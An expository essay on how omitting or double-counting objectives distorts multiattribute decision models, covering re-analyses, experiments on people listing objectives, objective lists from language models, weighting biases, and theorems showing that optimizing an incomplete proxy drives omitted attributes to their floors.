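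People often receive a list of attributes, such as a computer's specifications, without being asked what they want from the purchase. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* tests a two-step alternative by simulation. The decision maker first names the objectives and models how the listed attributes affect each one, then builds a preference model over the objectives. This produced less error than weighting the attributes directly, except when there were few attributes and objectives. The buyer might also notice that none of the listed attributes predicts one of the objectives, such as how long the computer will last.

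### Deletions from real applications

In a simulation, the researcher chooses how strongly the attributes correlate and how unequal the weights are, whereas a re-analysis takes both from a real case. Marttunen and colleagues re-analysed two completed environmental decisions. One concerned wastewater near Zürich, where three treatment plants were running close to capacity. The original project had compared 13 alternatives on 19 objectives, under four future scenarios, with ten stakeholders. The other was a land-use plan in Finland with 16 objectives.

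Marttunen and colleagues gave all the objectives equal weight, then changed the weight of one objective at a time to 0 and to 0.25 and looked at how the ranking changed. With 19 objectives, each starts at a weight of 1/19, or about 0.053, so deleting an objective changes its weight much less than raising it to 0.25 does. An objective can therefore seem influential on this test even if leaving it out would do no harm.

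They also built three alternative versions of the hierarchy and compared each stakeholder's overall values for the options with those from the original. They wanted to help analysts shorten an unwieldy list of objectives, and they considered removing those that seemed unimportant, differed little between the options or overlapped with others. Removing such objectives should distort the results less than forgetting objectives does, because people can forget important ones.

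Kusumastuti and John (2024), in *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, studied forgotten objectives more directly. They took published applications from fields such as energy planning, conservation and disaster management, and rebuilt the models with a subset of the original objectives. They then compared the reduced models with the full ones on top choice, value loss and ranking. The damage varied widely, depending mainly on the correlations between attributes, the competitiveness and spread of the options, and the steepness of the weights. An analyst estimating the harm from a missing objective in a new case will thus learn more from these three features of the case than from an average over past ones.

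### Correlations between attributes

The more closely the missing attribute tracks the others, the higher the hit rate. The effect is easiest to calculate for two random options with normally distributed scores. If the complete and incomplete scores have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both models prefer the same option is

½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

where the arcsine is in radians. Take five attributes with equal weights, one of which is missing. The two models agree 94% of the time if every pair of attributes has a correlation of 0.5, 85% if the attributes are unrelated, and 72% if the correlation is −0.2. Tossing a coin would give 50%. At −0.24, agreement falls to 61%, although the average loss is smaller than at −0.2.

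Marttunen and colleagues point out that objectives can correlate positively for different reasons. They may overlap, like the ecological quality of a lake and its water quality. One may be a means to the other, as when less phosphorus reduces the overgrowth of plants and algae. Or they may share a cause, as when poor maintenance of sewers leads to both groundwater contamination and breakdowns.

The reason for leaving out an attribute matters when new options arrive. Planners who leave out groundwater because it improves along with the pipes will do well as long as every option repairs the sewers in the same way. If a contractor offers a cheap repair that prevents collapses but still lets wastewater seep out, the model's score for that repair will include the benefit but not the harm to groundwater.

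The ranking is most likely to depend on the weights of two objectives when they have a strong negative correlation. Marttunen and colleagues call this a critical trade-off. They also suggest a quick check of the whole table of correlations. The result is less sensitive to changes in weights and scores when positive correlations far outnumber negative ones than when negative ones dominate.

### Competition and spread among the options

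An option that is best on every attribute ranks first no matter which attribute the model omits. In other cases, omitting an attribute changes the choice only if another option has a higher total score on the remaining attributes.

Apartment C is such a competitor. With C on the list, the renter makes the right choice after only one of the four possible omissions, and the average loss is 0.065. If the landlord withdraws C and the renter keeps the original scales, the renter correctly chooses B after three of the four omissions, and the average loss falls to 0.0375. But the typical wrong choice is now worse. With C available, the loss is only 0.055 for two of the three wrong choices, because C is nearly as good as B. Without C, the renter chooses wrongly only when quiet is left out, and the loss from choosing A is then 0.15. Close competition thus makes wrong choices more common, but many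 of the extra ones lead to only a small loss.

Spread is about how far apart the options are. If every difference between two options doubles, the incomplete model still makes the same choice, but a wrong choice costs twice as much. The Swiss alternatives differed far more on some attributes than on others:

| Objective | Worst alternative | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphate recovered from wastewater | 0% | 95% |
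| Energy use per person per year | 310 kWh | 5 kWh |
| Time demanded of each resident per year | 7 hours | 0 hours |
| Groundwater quality, nutrients (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Groundwater quality, biocides (0 to 1) | 1 | 1 |

All 13 alternatives score the same on biocides (chemicals that kill unwanted organisms) at the precision reported, so leaving that attribute out could not have changed the choice. The alternatives differ by only 0.03 points on nutrients in groundwater. Once an analyst rescales each attribute from 0 to 1, though, that difference looks as large as the whole range for phosphate, and only the weight can correct for this. Since people adjust weights too little for the range, a re-analysis may overstate the damage from deleting an attribute with a narrow range and understate it for one with a wide range.

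### Steepness of the weights

Weights are steep when a few attributes carry most of the total and flat when they share it evenly. The sets of weights that Fischer used in 1972 show the difference. If the five attributes are uncorrelated and equally spread, deleting one of them leaves the following correlations between the incomplete and complete scores:

| Deleted attribute | Equal weights | Mild weights (9, 7, 5, 3, 1) | Steep weights (81, 49, 25, 9, 1) |
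|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Second | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Third | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Fourth | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Fifth | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

If an analyst is equally likely to forget any attribute, the expected agreement between the models is almost the same with steep weights as with equal weights. With equal weights, every omission does the same moderate damage. With the steep weights, three of the five omissions do almost none, while forgetting the first attribute loses 43% of the gain over a random pick. Steep weights alone would therefore make the damage vary widely from one deletion to the next.

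In practice, single objectives tend to have modest weights. Marttunen and colleagues report that in most of the 61 hierarchies they had analysed earlier, the highest weight was between 0.1 and 0.25. If such a model leaves out one objective, the option it picks from a fixed list can fall short of the best one by at most a quarter of the scale. Public decisions may be unusually safe from this error because their lists of objectives are so long. Marttunen and colleagues describe how ecologists and engineers want all their indicators included, and how stakeholders specify in detail the fields they know best.

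However, people often forget more than one objective. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found that participants omitted nearly half of the objectives that they later recognised as relevant. If 19 uncorrelated objectives have equal weight and spread, dropping one leaves a correlation of 0.97 between the reduced and complete scores, and the two models rank 93% of random pairs in the same order. Dropping nine lowers the correlation to 0.73 and the agreement to 76%. The nine missing weights add up to 0.47, so the option chosen without them could score at most 0.47 below the best one, which is almost half the scale.

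### When the complete model is itself wrong

A deletion study measures how far the shorter model departs from the longer one and counts every difference as a loss. This is sound in a simulation, where the researcher has defined the decision maker's true preferences. In a re-analysis, the longer model is only what a particular group agreed on, and that group may also have left out something important. The measured value loss then excludes the effect of anything missing from both models.

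The published model may also include too many objectives. Marttunen and colleagues note that stakeholders sometimes want to add objectives because these favour the option they already prefer. The layout of the hierarchy can also distort the weights. Experiments on splitting bias found that dividing an objective into parts can raise its total weight, even though the parts add no new information.

A deletion study can record an improvement as a loss if the longer model double-counts something. Suppose an analyst treats as complete the version of the renter's model that counts the commute three times, as travel time, distance and train stops. It ranks A first, with 0.68 to B's 0.64. Deleting the two duplicates puts B, the option the renter actually prefers, back on top, but the analyst would record a miss with a value loss of 0.04.

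### Options drawn up before the deletion

Re-analyses probably understate the loss from forgetting an objective early on, because they delete the objective from a finished application but keep the options that planners drew up with it in mind. In Zürich, some of the alternatives recovered most of the phosphate from wastewater. Deleting phosphate from the finished model leaves these alternatives on the list, where they can still rank first on the remaining objectives. Planners who had never thought of recovering phosphate might not have proposed any of them, and the loss would then be the gap between the chosen option and one that nobody put forward.

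The same fixed list also limits the loss from leaving out an attribute, because nobody designed the options to score well on the shortened model. The most demanding of the 13 wastewater systems takes seven hours a year from each resident. With equal weights on all 19 objectives, the difference between seven hours and none is worth 0.053, so leaving out residents' time can lose at most that much value. An engineer or a computer program told to improve the other 18 scores might try to do so by leaving more of the upkeep to households. If the resulting system took 35 hours a year from each resident, and every hour counted the same, it would lose 0.26 on the original scale compared with a system that took none, which is five times the maximum loss among the original 13.

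## Experiments on people who list and weight objectives

In a deletion study, the researcher chooses which objective to omit. To learn which objectives people leave out in practice, and how much they care about them, researchers have to ask people. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) did this in *Generating Objectives*, which reports three studies of business students and one case at a company. Other experiments examine the opposite mistake, in which an objective gets too much weight because it appears in the model more than once.

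### Objectives left off the list

The three studies followed the same steps. Participants were asked to write down every objective that mattered to them in a particular decision. They then received a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones relevant to them, and matched their own entries to the ticked items. A ticked item without a match was an objective they cared about but had failed to write down.

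In the first study, full-time MBA students listed their objectives for choosing a business school, a choice they had already made. In the second, students in a weekend programme for executives listed their objectives for the same choice. In the third, students looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives, received a reminder partway through, and were encouraged to consult other people.

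| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives | On own list | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executives) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Bond and colleagues describe the missing share as nearly half, but it is 53% to 56% by these averages. An extra week of thinking made little difference.

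Many of the missed objectives were important. In the first study, 10% of participants had failed to list the objective they later ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. Those participants ranked the objectives straight after the matching step, so they may have favoured the ones they remembered writing. The executives therefore ranked theirs by e-mail about a week later. Of these, 35% had missed their top objective and 79% had missed at least one of their top five. The internship students rated importance from 1 to 9, and gave an average of 6.8 to the objectives they had missed and 7.4 to those they had listed.

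If these ratings were weights, the missed objectives would account for about 52% of the total. The ratings are only a rough guide, because a proper weight also depends on how much the available internships differ on that objective. Bond and colleagues did not test whether the incomplete lists led to worse choices.

### Twelve executives at Seagate

Students in an experiment may not try very hard, but the executives in the company case had a strong reason to be thorough. In the mid-1990s the disc-drive maker Seagate was combining about a dozen acquired firms into a software company, and Keeney interviewed 12 of its executives about what the new company should achieve. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered customers, employees, shareholders and society in turn. Keeney then sent each executive a written list to correct and extend.

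The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half.

Combining lists captured many more of the objectives. Based on the published counts of how many executives named each objective, three executives picked at random would together have named about 28 of the 39, and six about 35. The objectives most likely to be missed were those that few executives named, such as being a good corporate citizen, which only one mentioned, compared with nine for sustaining growth. The executives did not rate the objectives, so the importance of the missing ones is unknown. Some may also have left out an objective because they saw it as a colleague's responsibility.

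### Whether the master list suggests objectives

A master list might give people new objectives instead of revealing the ones they already have. Someone may tick "allows me to meet interesting people" because it sounds sensible, without having cared about it before.

In the internship study, Bond and colleagues added two items as checks to the lists of objectives that students rated. The first, mentoring other employees, was a bogus objective that no student had mentioned and that was not on the master list. Its average rating was 2.9. The second, improving communication skills, was on the master list, but only five students had ticked it. It averaged 4.7, compared with 6.8 for the missed objectives. Participants were anonymous, so they had little reason to tick boxes to look thorough.

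These checks make the objection less plausible but don't rule it out. Mentoring staff is an odd goal for an intern, so it was easy to reject. Most students had not considered the objective rated 4.7 relevant, yet that rating is close to the middle of the scale, so people seem to give some credit to any reasonable objective they are shown. The students had also already ticked the missed objectives as relevant and may have wanted to be consistent.

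The matching step probably introduced an error in the other direction, making the students' own lists look more complete than they were. For example, one student counted a multicultural group of coworkers as a match for "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers", and Bond and colleagues accepted such matches.

Better evidence comes from asking people for more objectives without showing them any. If the missing objectives came only from the master list, people should have little to add.

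### Prompts that lengthen the list

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) had 295 MBA students list their objectives for an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average, then received one of six prompts. The mildest was a request to review their list and add anything they had missed. The other five opened with the statement that people usually list less than half of their important objectives at the first attempt and can find more with a little effort.

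| Prompt | Average number added | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Explanation, add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Explanation, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Explanation, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Explanation, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Explanation, add any, with four categories | 3.56 | 81% |

Asking students to check their lists led to almost no additions, because most thought their lists were already complete. Telling them that their lists were probably incomplete led to five times as many additions. Setting a high target of nine led to even more, although the average student fell well short of it. Bond and colleagues recommend asking people to roughly double their first list.

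The students rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones, at 7.23 and 7.28 out of 9. But they had been told in the explanation that missed objectives are just as important, which may have influenced the ratings. An earlier experiment avoided this problem. Twenty doctoral students listed objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added more under headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". A week later, those who had added any rated them 7.3 on average, compared with 7.7 for their original objectives. Nobody had suggested the added objectives to them, so a master list cannot fully explain why people rate added objectives highly.

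Seeing sample objectives helped people less than being asked to think again. In an experiment with 158 MBA students, one group saw four sample objectives before starting. After an adjustment for the samples, this group listed about as many objectives as an unaided group, but later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives on the master list that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for the unaided group. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list makes the rest harder to recall.

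The reason people miss so many objectives is less clear. When 78 students explained why they had left out objectives in choosing a poster, 49% said they had thought too narrowly and 36% said they had not thought hard enough. Bond and colleagues also looked for narrow thinking in the first business-school study. They divided the master list into four categories and found that participants had named an average of 2.60 objectives in their fullest category but only 0.58 in their emptiest. They took this as strong evidence of narrow thinking, but they had ranked each person's categories by the same counts they were comparing. If fourteen objectives are divided as evenly as possible into four categories and someone picks six at random, the fullest category will contain about 2.5 of the six on average and the emptiest about 0.6, so chance could account for nearly all of the pattern.

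### Lists from language models

A language model can list objectives in seconds, so it could help people who forget half of theirs. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), compared such lists with six sets of objectives that experienced decision analysts had published, on subjects from evacuating buildings to planning drug research. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that current systems have long surpassed. They scored each list from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and at least one of the analysts who wrote each published set reviewed the scores.

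Individual objectives were mostly sound. The median score was 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. The lists as wholes did badly, with medians of 2.75 for completeness, 3 for avoiding redundancy and 2 for concision. Nearly every list had 20 entries, yet the model left out some things that the experts considered important:

| Decision | Missing from the model's lists |
|---|---|
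| Evacuating large buildings | Risks to responders, effects on friends and relatives, property operations |
| Automated driving | Speed and comfort |
| Early drug development | Economic cost to society |

A longer prompt, with explanations of all nine properties and an instruction to leave out objectives that were only means to others, barely improved the scores. For two of the decisions, Simon and Siebert then gave the model ways to think up objectives, such as imagining an ideal option, and criticised its first answer as an expert would. With both techniques, the lists shrank to six objectives and the redundancy scores rose from 2 and 2.5 to 5. Completeness rose from 3 to 4 in one case and fell from 5 to 4.5 in the other.

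Keeney, who reviewed the evacuation lists, judged that "both lists are better than most individuals could create", but that neither was good enough for a serious analysis. The comparison with individuals is his impression, since Simon and Siebert did not ask anyone to write a list unaided. A test of whether a model supplies what people forget would follow the 2008 design, with people writing their own lists, seeing the model's, and rating any objectives they recognised as missing from their own.

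In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators identified the criteria for a set of decisions, and a separate language model judged which of several methods had generated the closest match. With Qwen2.5, dividing the work among several AI agents gave the best match in 38 of 75 cases. This test also doesn't measure how well a method finds omissions, because a model gets no credit for an important criterion that the annotators missed.

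Simon and Siebert recommend that people brainstorm first, so that the model's list does not narrow their thinking, then merge the two lists and remove the overlap. They illustrate this with energy planning for a defence department, using a human list of nine objectives that they made up and deliberately left imperfect. The model listed twelve. The merged list kept two of the model's objectives that were missing from the human list: protecting the energy supply from hostile interference and reducing the logistical burden of supplying energy. In the final edit, they combined the first with a similar objective and removed the second because others already covered it. A model's criteria are also treated as a starting point in *CritLens* (2026), a visual tool for choosing products from reviews, where users look for gaps and delete criteria that the model has invented.

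### Counting an objective twice

The effect of a duplicate is easy to calculate. If an attribute has weight w and the analyst enters it twice at that weight, the weights add up to 1 + w. After rescaling, the two copies together have a weight of

2w / (1 + w)

This is why the weight on the renter's commute rose from 0.20 to 0.33 when distance was added. With m copies, the combined weight is mw / (1 + (m − 1)w).

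| Correct weight | Entered twice | Entered three times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

A small weight nearly doubles, while a large one grows by a smaller proportion because it already has much of the total.

On a fixed list, the limit on the loss is the same size as for leaving the attribute out. Suppose the model with the duplicate picks option c, although b is truly the best. Before rescaling, it scores each option as V + w·vₖ, where vₖ is the score on the duplicated attribute. Since c wins,

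V(b) − V(c) ≤ w·[vₖ(c) − vₖ(b)]

The loss is therefore at most w, and each extra copy raises the limit by w. The renter who counted the commute three times picked A over B. The two apartments differ by 0.5 on commuting, so the limit was 2 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the actual loss was 0.15.

The two errors have very different effects when new options can appear. A renter who counts the commute twice still gives quiet a weight of 0.25, instead of the correct 0.30. In this model, the apartment above the nightclub scores 0.38 and B scores 0.67, so the renter turns down the nightclub apartment, which got a perfect score in the model that leaves out quiet.

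### Splitting an objective into parts

People can also give an objective too much weight without entering anything twice. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked participants to weight the attributes in a hierarchy with three objectives. The objectives stayed the same, but the number of attributes specifying them ranged from three to six. An objective received significantly more weight when it was described in more detail. The bias appeared with several weighting methods, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred weights from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out the parts of an objective makes them more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

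Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, review five studies that all found that weights changed when an objective was split. One of the five, by Borcherding and von Winterfeldt (1988), also found that an objective gets more weight when it is higher in the hierarchy. Telling people about the bias does not reliably prevent it, and some students in a later experiment treated the task as an exercise in arithmetic.

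In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object that earlier researchers used group averages to draw conclusions about individuals. If an objective's average weight rises by 0.10 when it is split, everyone may have added 0.10, or three-quarters of the group may have added 0.20 while the rest subtracted 0.20. The experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) confirmed that splitting an objective can raise or lower the weight an individual gives it. The proposed explanation is that the numbers people give mainly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how strongly they prefer one to another.

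Suppose, for example, that the renter always gives 100 points to the most important item, 80 to the next, then 60 and 40. If the order is rent, comfort, commute, comfort gets 80 of 240 points, or 0.33. If comfort is split into quiet and floor area, the order might become rent, quiet, commute, floor area, and the two parts of comfort together get 120 of 280 points, or 0.43. Splitting can also reduce comfort's share. If comfort ranks first as a whole, it gets 100 of 240 points, or 0.42, but if its two parts both rank below rent and commute, they get 100 of 280, or 0.36.

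Jacobi and Hobbs offer another explanation in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007). They assume that people start with equal weights and adjust them too little to match their real preferences. If the renter adjusts them only halfway, the weights depend on whether the analyst asks about all four attributes directly, or first about rent, commute and comfort and then about the two parts of comfort.

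| | Correct weight | Asked directly | Asked in two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.400 | 0.325 | 0.367 |
| Commute | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.267 |
| Quiet | 0.300 | 0.275 | 0.229 |
| Floor area | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.138 |
| Comfort in total | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.367 |

Asking directly gives comfort too much weight because it has two entries. Asking in two stages gives it too little, and gives commuting more weight than quiet. B remains the best apartment either way, but its lead over A, which should be 0.15, is 0.17 with the first set of weights and 0.07 with the second. An analyst who knew that the renter had adjusted the weights only halfway could reverse the calculation and recover the correct ones.

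### Weights in 61 real cases

Most of these experiments used students and hypothetical decisions. Marttunen and colleagues therefore looked for the same biases in 61 published environmental and energy decisions, with 230 sets of weights. They could not test the splitting bias directly, because it mainly affects people who weight all the detailed objectives at once, and only one of the papers reported that method. In nearly all the others, people weighted the broad goals first and then divided each goal's weight among its parts.

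In 71% of 103 sets of weights obtained in stages, Marttunen and colleagues found that objectives in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than those in the largest. They call this pattern the asymmetry bias. Suppose seven objectives are equally important, with two under one goal and five under another. Each should have a weight of 0.14. If people give the two goals equal weight, the two objectives under the first goal get 0.25 each and the five under the second get 0.10 each.

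But the same pattern would appear if nobody were biased. If two goals are equally important and planners divide one into two parts and the other into five, then 0.25 and 0.10 are the correct weights for the parts. Marttunen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know the participants' true preferences. Experiments can detect a bias because they change the hierarchy while keeping the objectives the same, but the published cases do not allow that comparison.

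The cases give little support to the idea that people weight everything equally. Among the broad goals, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. This does not refute the model of Jacobi and Hobbs, since people with strong preferences could start from equal weights, adjust them too little and still end up with unequal weights.

A distorted weight may also matter less by the end of the analysis. In one of the experiments in Sun (2026), *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, a preference for the existing option influenced people's weights but had much less effect on the final decision. But Sun notes that errors can also build up from one stage to the next, and that evidence on biases inside these methods is still limited.

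### Why a fuller list invites double counting

A longer list is not always more complete. In the 2010 experiment with 158 students, a third group wrote their objectives under headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs". They listed 12.7 objectives on average, compared with 9.2 for the unaided group, but both groups later recognised an average of 7.9 objectives they had missed. The headings led people to describe the same concerns in more detail. Similarly, the doctoral students added 4.5 entries on average, but these covered only 2.9 further objectives on the master list. The internship experiment counted only entries, so the 4.87 additions from its most successful prompt probably include some repetition.

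The 2008 master lists also contained overlapping items. An internship could enhance a student's résumé, be at a respected company, and improve the student's chances of a full-time job, but a student might value the first two only because they help with the third. Bond and colleagues deliberately counted both means and ends, because one person's means can be another's end. Their figures therefore measure how many considerations people overlook, but a value model built only on ends might be missing fewer attributes. If job prospects should have a weight of 0.20 and all three items enter the model at that weight, job prospects end up with 0.43 after the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

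People can give a means too much weight even when the model doesn't also include the end it serves. Marttunen and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment on pollution control in which participants gave the level of emissions more weight than the resulting illness justified. A model that included both emissions and illness would count the same harm twice and probably exaggerate one of the two counts.

Long lists can also reduce the weight of an important objective. In the 61 cases, the highest weight averaged 0.40 when there were at most five objectives and 0.18 when there were more than fifteen. In three cases with 17 to 27 objectives, the five to eight least important ones together weighed as much as the most important one. If those small objectives overlap, a minor concern could be counted several times and offset the most important objective.

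Analysts can deal with the two errors at different stages. Bond and colleagues recommend collecting as many objectives as possible, then choosing which ones to use for each purpose. Of 30 objectives, 19 might help invent options and only 5 might enter the formal model. To separate means from ends, the analyst asks why each objective matters. A student who wants a respected employer "because it helps me get a job" has named a means. Asking why may also reveal an end missing from the list. But an analyst who mistakes an end for a means when shortening the list will remove something that nothing else in the model covers.

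### Objectives inferred from what people say

Developers who want an AI system to learn its objective from people could ask those people what makes a good answer and weight each quality by how often they mention it. In the Seagate interviews, nine executives mentioned sustaining growth and one mentioned being a good corporate citizen, so this method would give growth nine times the weight. But the managers accepted both as company goals, and nobody had asked them which mattered more.

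Comparing two answers may remind people of objectives they would leave out when writing their own list, much as a master list does. A person who didn't think to list politeness may still mark down a rude reply. But a comparison can only remind people of qualities on which the two answers visibly differ, so they may not notice that both lack a safety warning.

It would also be a mistake to turn every suggested quality into a separate reward, because many of them would overlap. But a developer who assumes that unlisted qualities are unimportant risks the more dangerous error of leaving out one that matters. In the second study, 35% of the executives failed to list the objective they ranked first, so giving unlisted objectives zero weight would have removed it.

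## Theorems on optimizing an incomplete objective

A developer who leaves a quality out of an AI system's objective, giving it zero weight, risks more than the renter who forgot about quiet. The renter chose from a fixed list of apartments and could lose at most 0.30, but an AI system that can change the world to raise its score isn't limited to a fixed list of options. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two theorems about how bad the outcome can then get.

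### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about, and higher numbers are better. Because resources are limited, a state is feasible only if its cost, given by a function C, is at most 0. C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute i also has a lower bound, bᵢ.

The person's true utility U is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, but it need not be a weighted sum. The system optimizes a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes and increases in each of those J. Neth (2026) calls this a subset proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization*. A tradeoff proxy, by contrast, includes every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that tradeoff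 proxies can also do harm when the feasible set is bounded.

The system moves continuously from a starting state through feasible ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value, whatever route or algorithm the system uses. Their results therefore apply to any method that optimizes the proxy successfully, but they don't show how long the damage takes to appear.

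### Omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 states that if the system settles at some final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there.

To prove this, suppose the system has settled at a state that maximizes the proxy while some omitted attribute, such as quiet, is still above its floor. Lowering quiet slightly leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on quiet. It also lowers C, which is strictly increasing, and so frees some resources. Because C is continuous, these resources allow a small increase in some attribute that the proxy does include, which raises the proxy. The resulting state is feasible and has a higher proxy value than the supposed maximum, which is a contradiction.

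The proof doesn't use the true utility, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers a proxy made of things nobody values for their own sake. If a person cares only about x, and the system maximizes y because the two used to rise together, x still ends at its minimum.

The proof relies heavily on the assumption that C is strictly increasing. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wrote that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work" and that a cursory reader could miss this. The assumption means that the system can always get a little more of what the proxy counts by giving up a little of what the proxy leaves out. The contractor's cheap, leaky sewer repair allows this trade, unlike repairs that protect both the pipes and the groundwater. A system that searches widely is more likely to find repairs like the contractor's, so the assumption becomes more plausible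 as optimization pressure grows, but the theorem assumes it from the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that ending with the omitted attribute at its floor "may not even be suboptimal", since the best feasible state might also have it there. The amount of harm depends on where the floor is and what the attribute is worth there.

### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the attributes can sum to at most 100.

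In the best state, each of the four attributes is 5, since 4 × 5² = 100, and the total is 20. If the proxy is the sum of only n of the attributes, the system divides the 100 equally among those n and leaves the rest at zero. Each included attribute then reaches 10/√n, so the total is 10√n.

| Attributes in the proxy | Level of each included attribute | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
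| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers in the example include only revenue and engagement. The system begins with a chronological or random ranking, which gives users plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose the four attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 7. Their squares sum to 93, so some resources are unused. The table shows one possible route, where the system first uses the spare resources and then reduces diversity and well-being in proportion.

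| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 17.0 |
| Spare resources used | 2.7 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 18.5 |
| Highest true utility | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Back to the starting utility | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system passes very close to the best possible state and keeps going because the proxy is still rising. As the proxy rises by a final 0.4 or so, true utility falls by 2.9. Designers who watched only the proxy would see continued improvement that gradually slowed.

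The damage is limited in this example because the omitted attributes stop at zero, even if their floors are at −1,000. A diversity of −3 contributes 9 to the sum of squares, as much as a diversity of 3, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The model requires a strictly increasing constraint, and this one is not strictly increasing below zero, so neither theorem applies there.

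Whether users end up worse off than before also depends on the attributes' starting values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that optimizing any pair of attributes eventually produces a net loss. But a system that started at 1, 1, 5 and 5, for a total of 12, would still end at 14.1 and leave its users better off.

### What happens when the floor drops

Neth gives a smaller example that does satisfy the model's assumptions. A person cares about two things, say happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true utility is x + y. A state is feasible if

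2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

and both floors are 0. It may help to think of 2ˣ and 2ʸ as the amounts of some resource spent on each attribute, with 20 units in total. Every doubling of the amount spent on an attribute raises it by 1.

The best state allocates 10 units to each attribute, which gives x = y = 3.32 and a total of 6.64. If the system maximizes x alone, it lowers y to its floor of 0, which still uses one unit because 2⁰ = 1. The other 19 units raise x to 4.25, so true utility is also 4.25. A person who started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, has lost 1.75, while a person who started at (2, 2), with a total of 4, has gained 0.25.

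If the floor on y drops, the system can take part of that last unit too.

| Floor on y | Final x | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 raises x by only 0.07 but reduces true utility by about 100. The system gives x 5% more of the resource by taking almost all of what was left for y.

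Nothing stops this, even though the trade keeps getting worse. At the best state, giving up a small amount of y yields an equal amount of x. By the time y reaches 0, the same sacrifice yields only a nineteenth as much, and at −10 it yields less than a twenty-thousandth. A person who cared about both attributes would stop at the best state, because every trade beyond it would leave them worse off. But the proxy doesn't include y, so any gain in x raises it, however small the gain and however much y is lost.

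A small change in the floor can turn a gain into a loss. The person who started at (2, 2) gains if the floor on y is 0 but loses if it is below about −0.26. The person who started at (3, 3) loses with any floor below 2.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives a general condition under which a low enough floor makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. Ignoring the floors, the set of states that the cost function allows and that have utility of at least u must be compact for every utility level u. A compact set includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity in any direction. The set always includes its boundary in this model because U and C are continuous, so the condition only requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that the cost function rules out or that has utility below u.

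By the theorem, this condition is equivalent to the following property. For every utility level u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute the proxy omits, there is some level B such that if the attribute's floor is below B, optimizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower.

The proof that compactness leads to harm resembles the proof of Theorem 1. Because the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy value. If the floor is low enough, lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state frees resources to use on an attribute in the proxy. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so a system that keeps raising the proxy must end up among the states with a utility below u.

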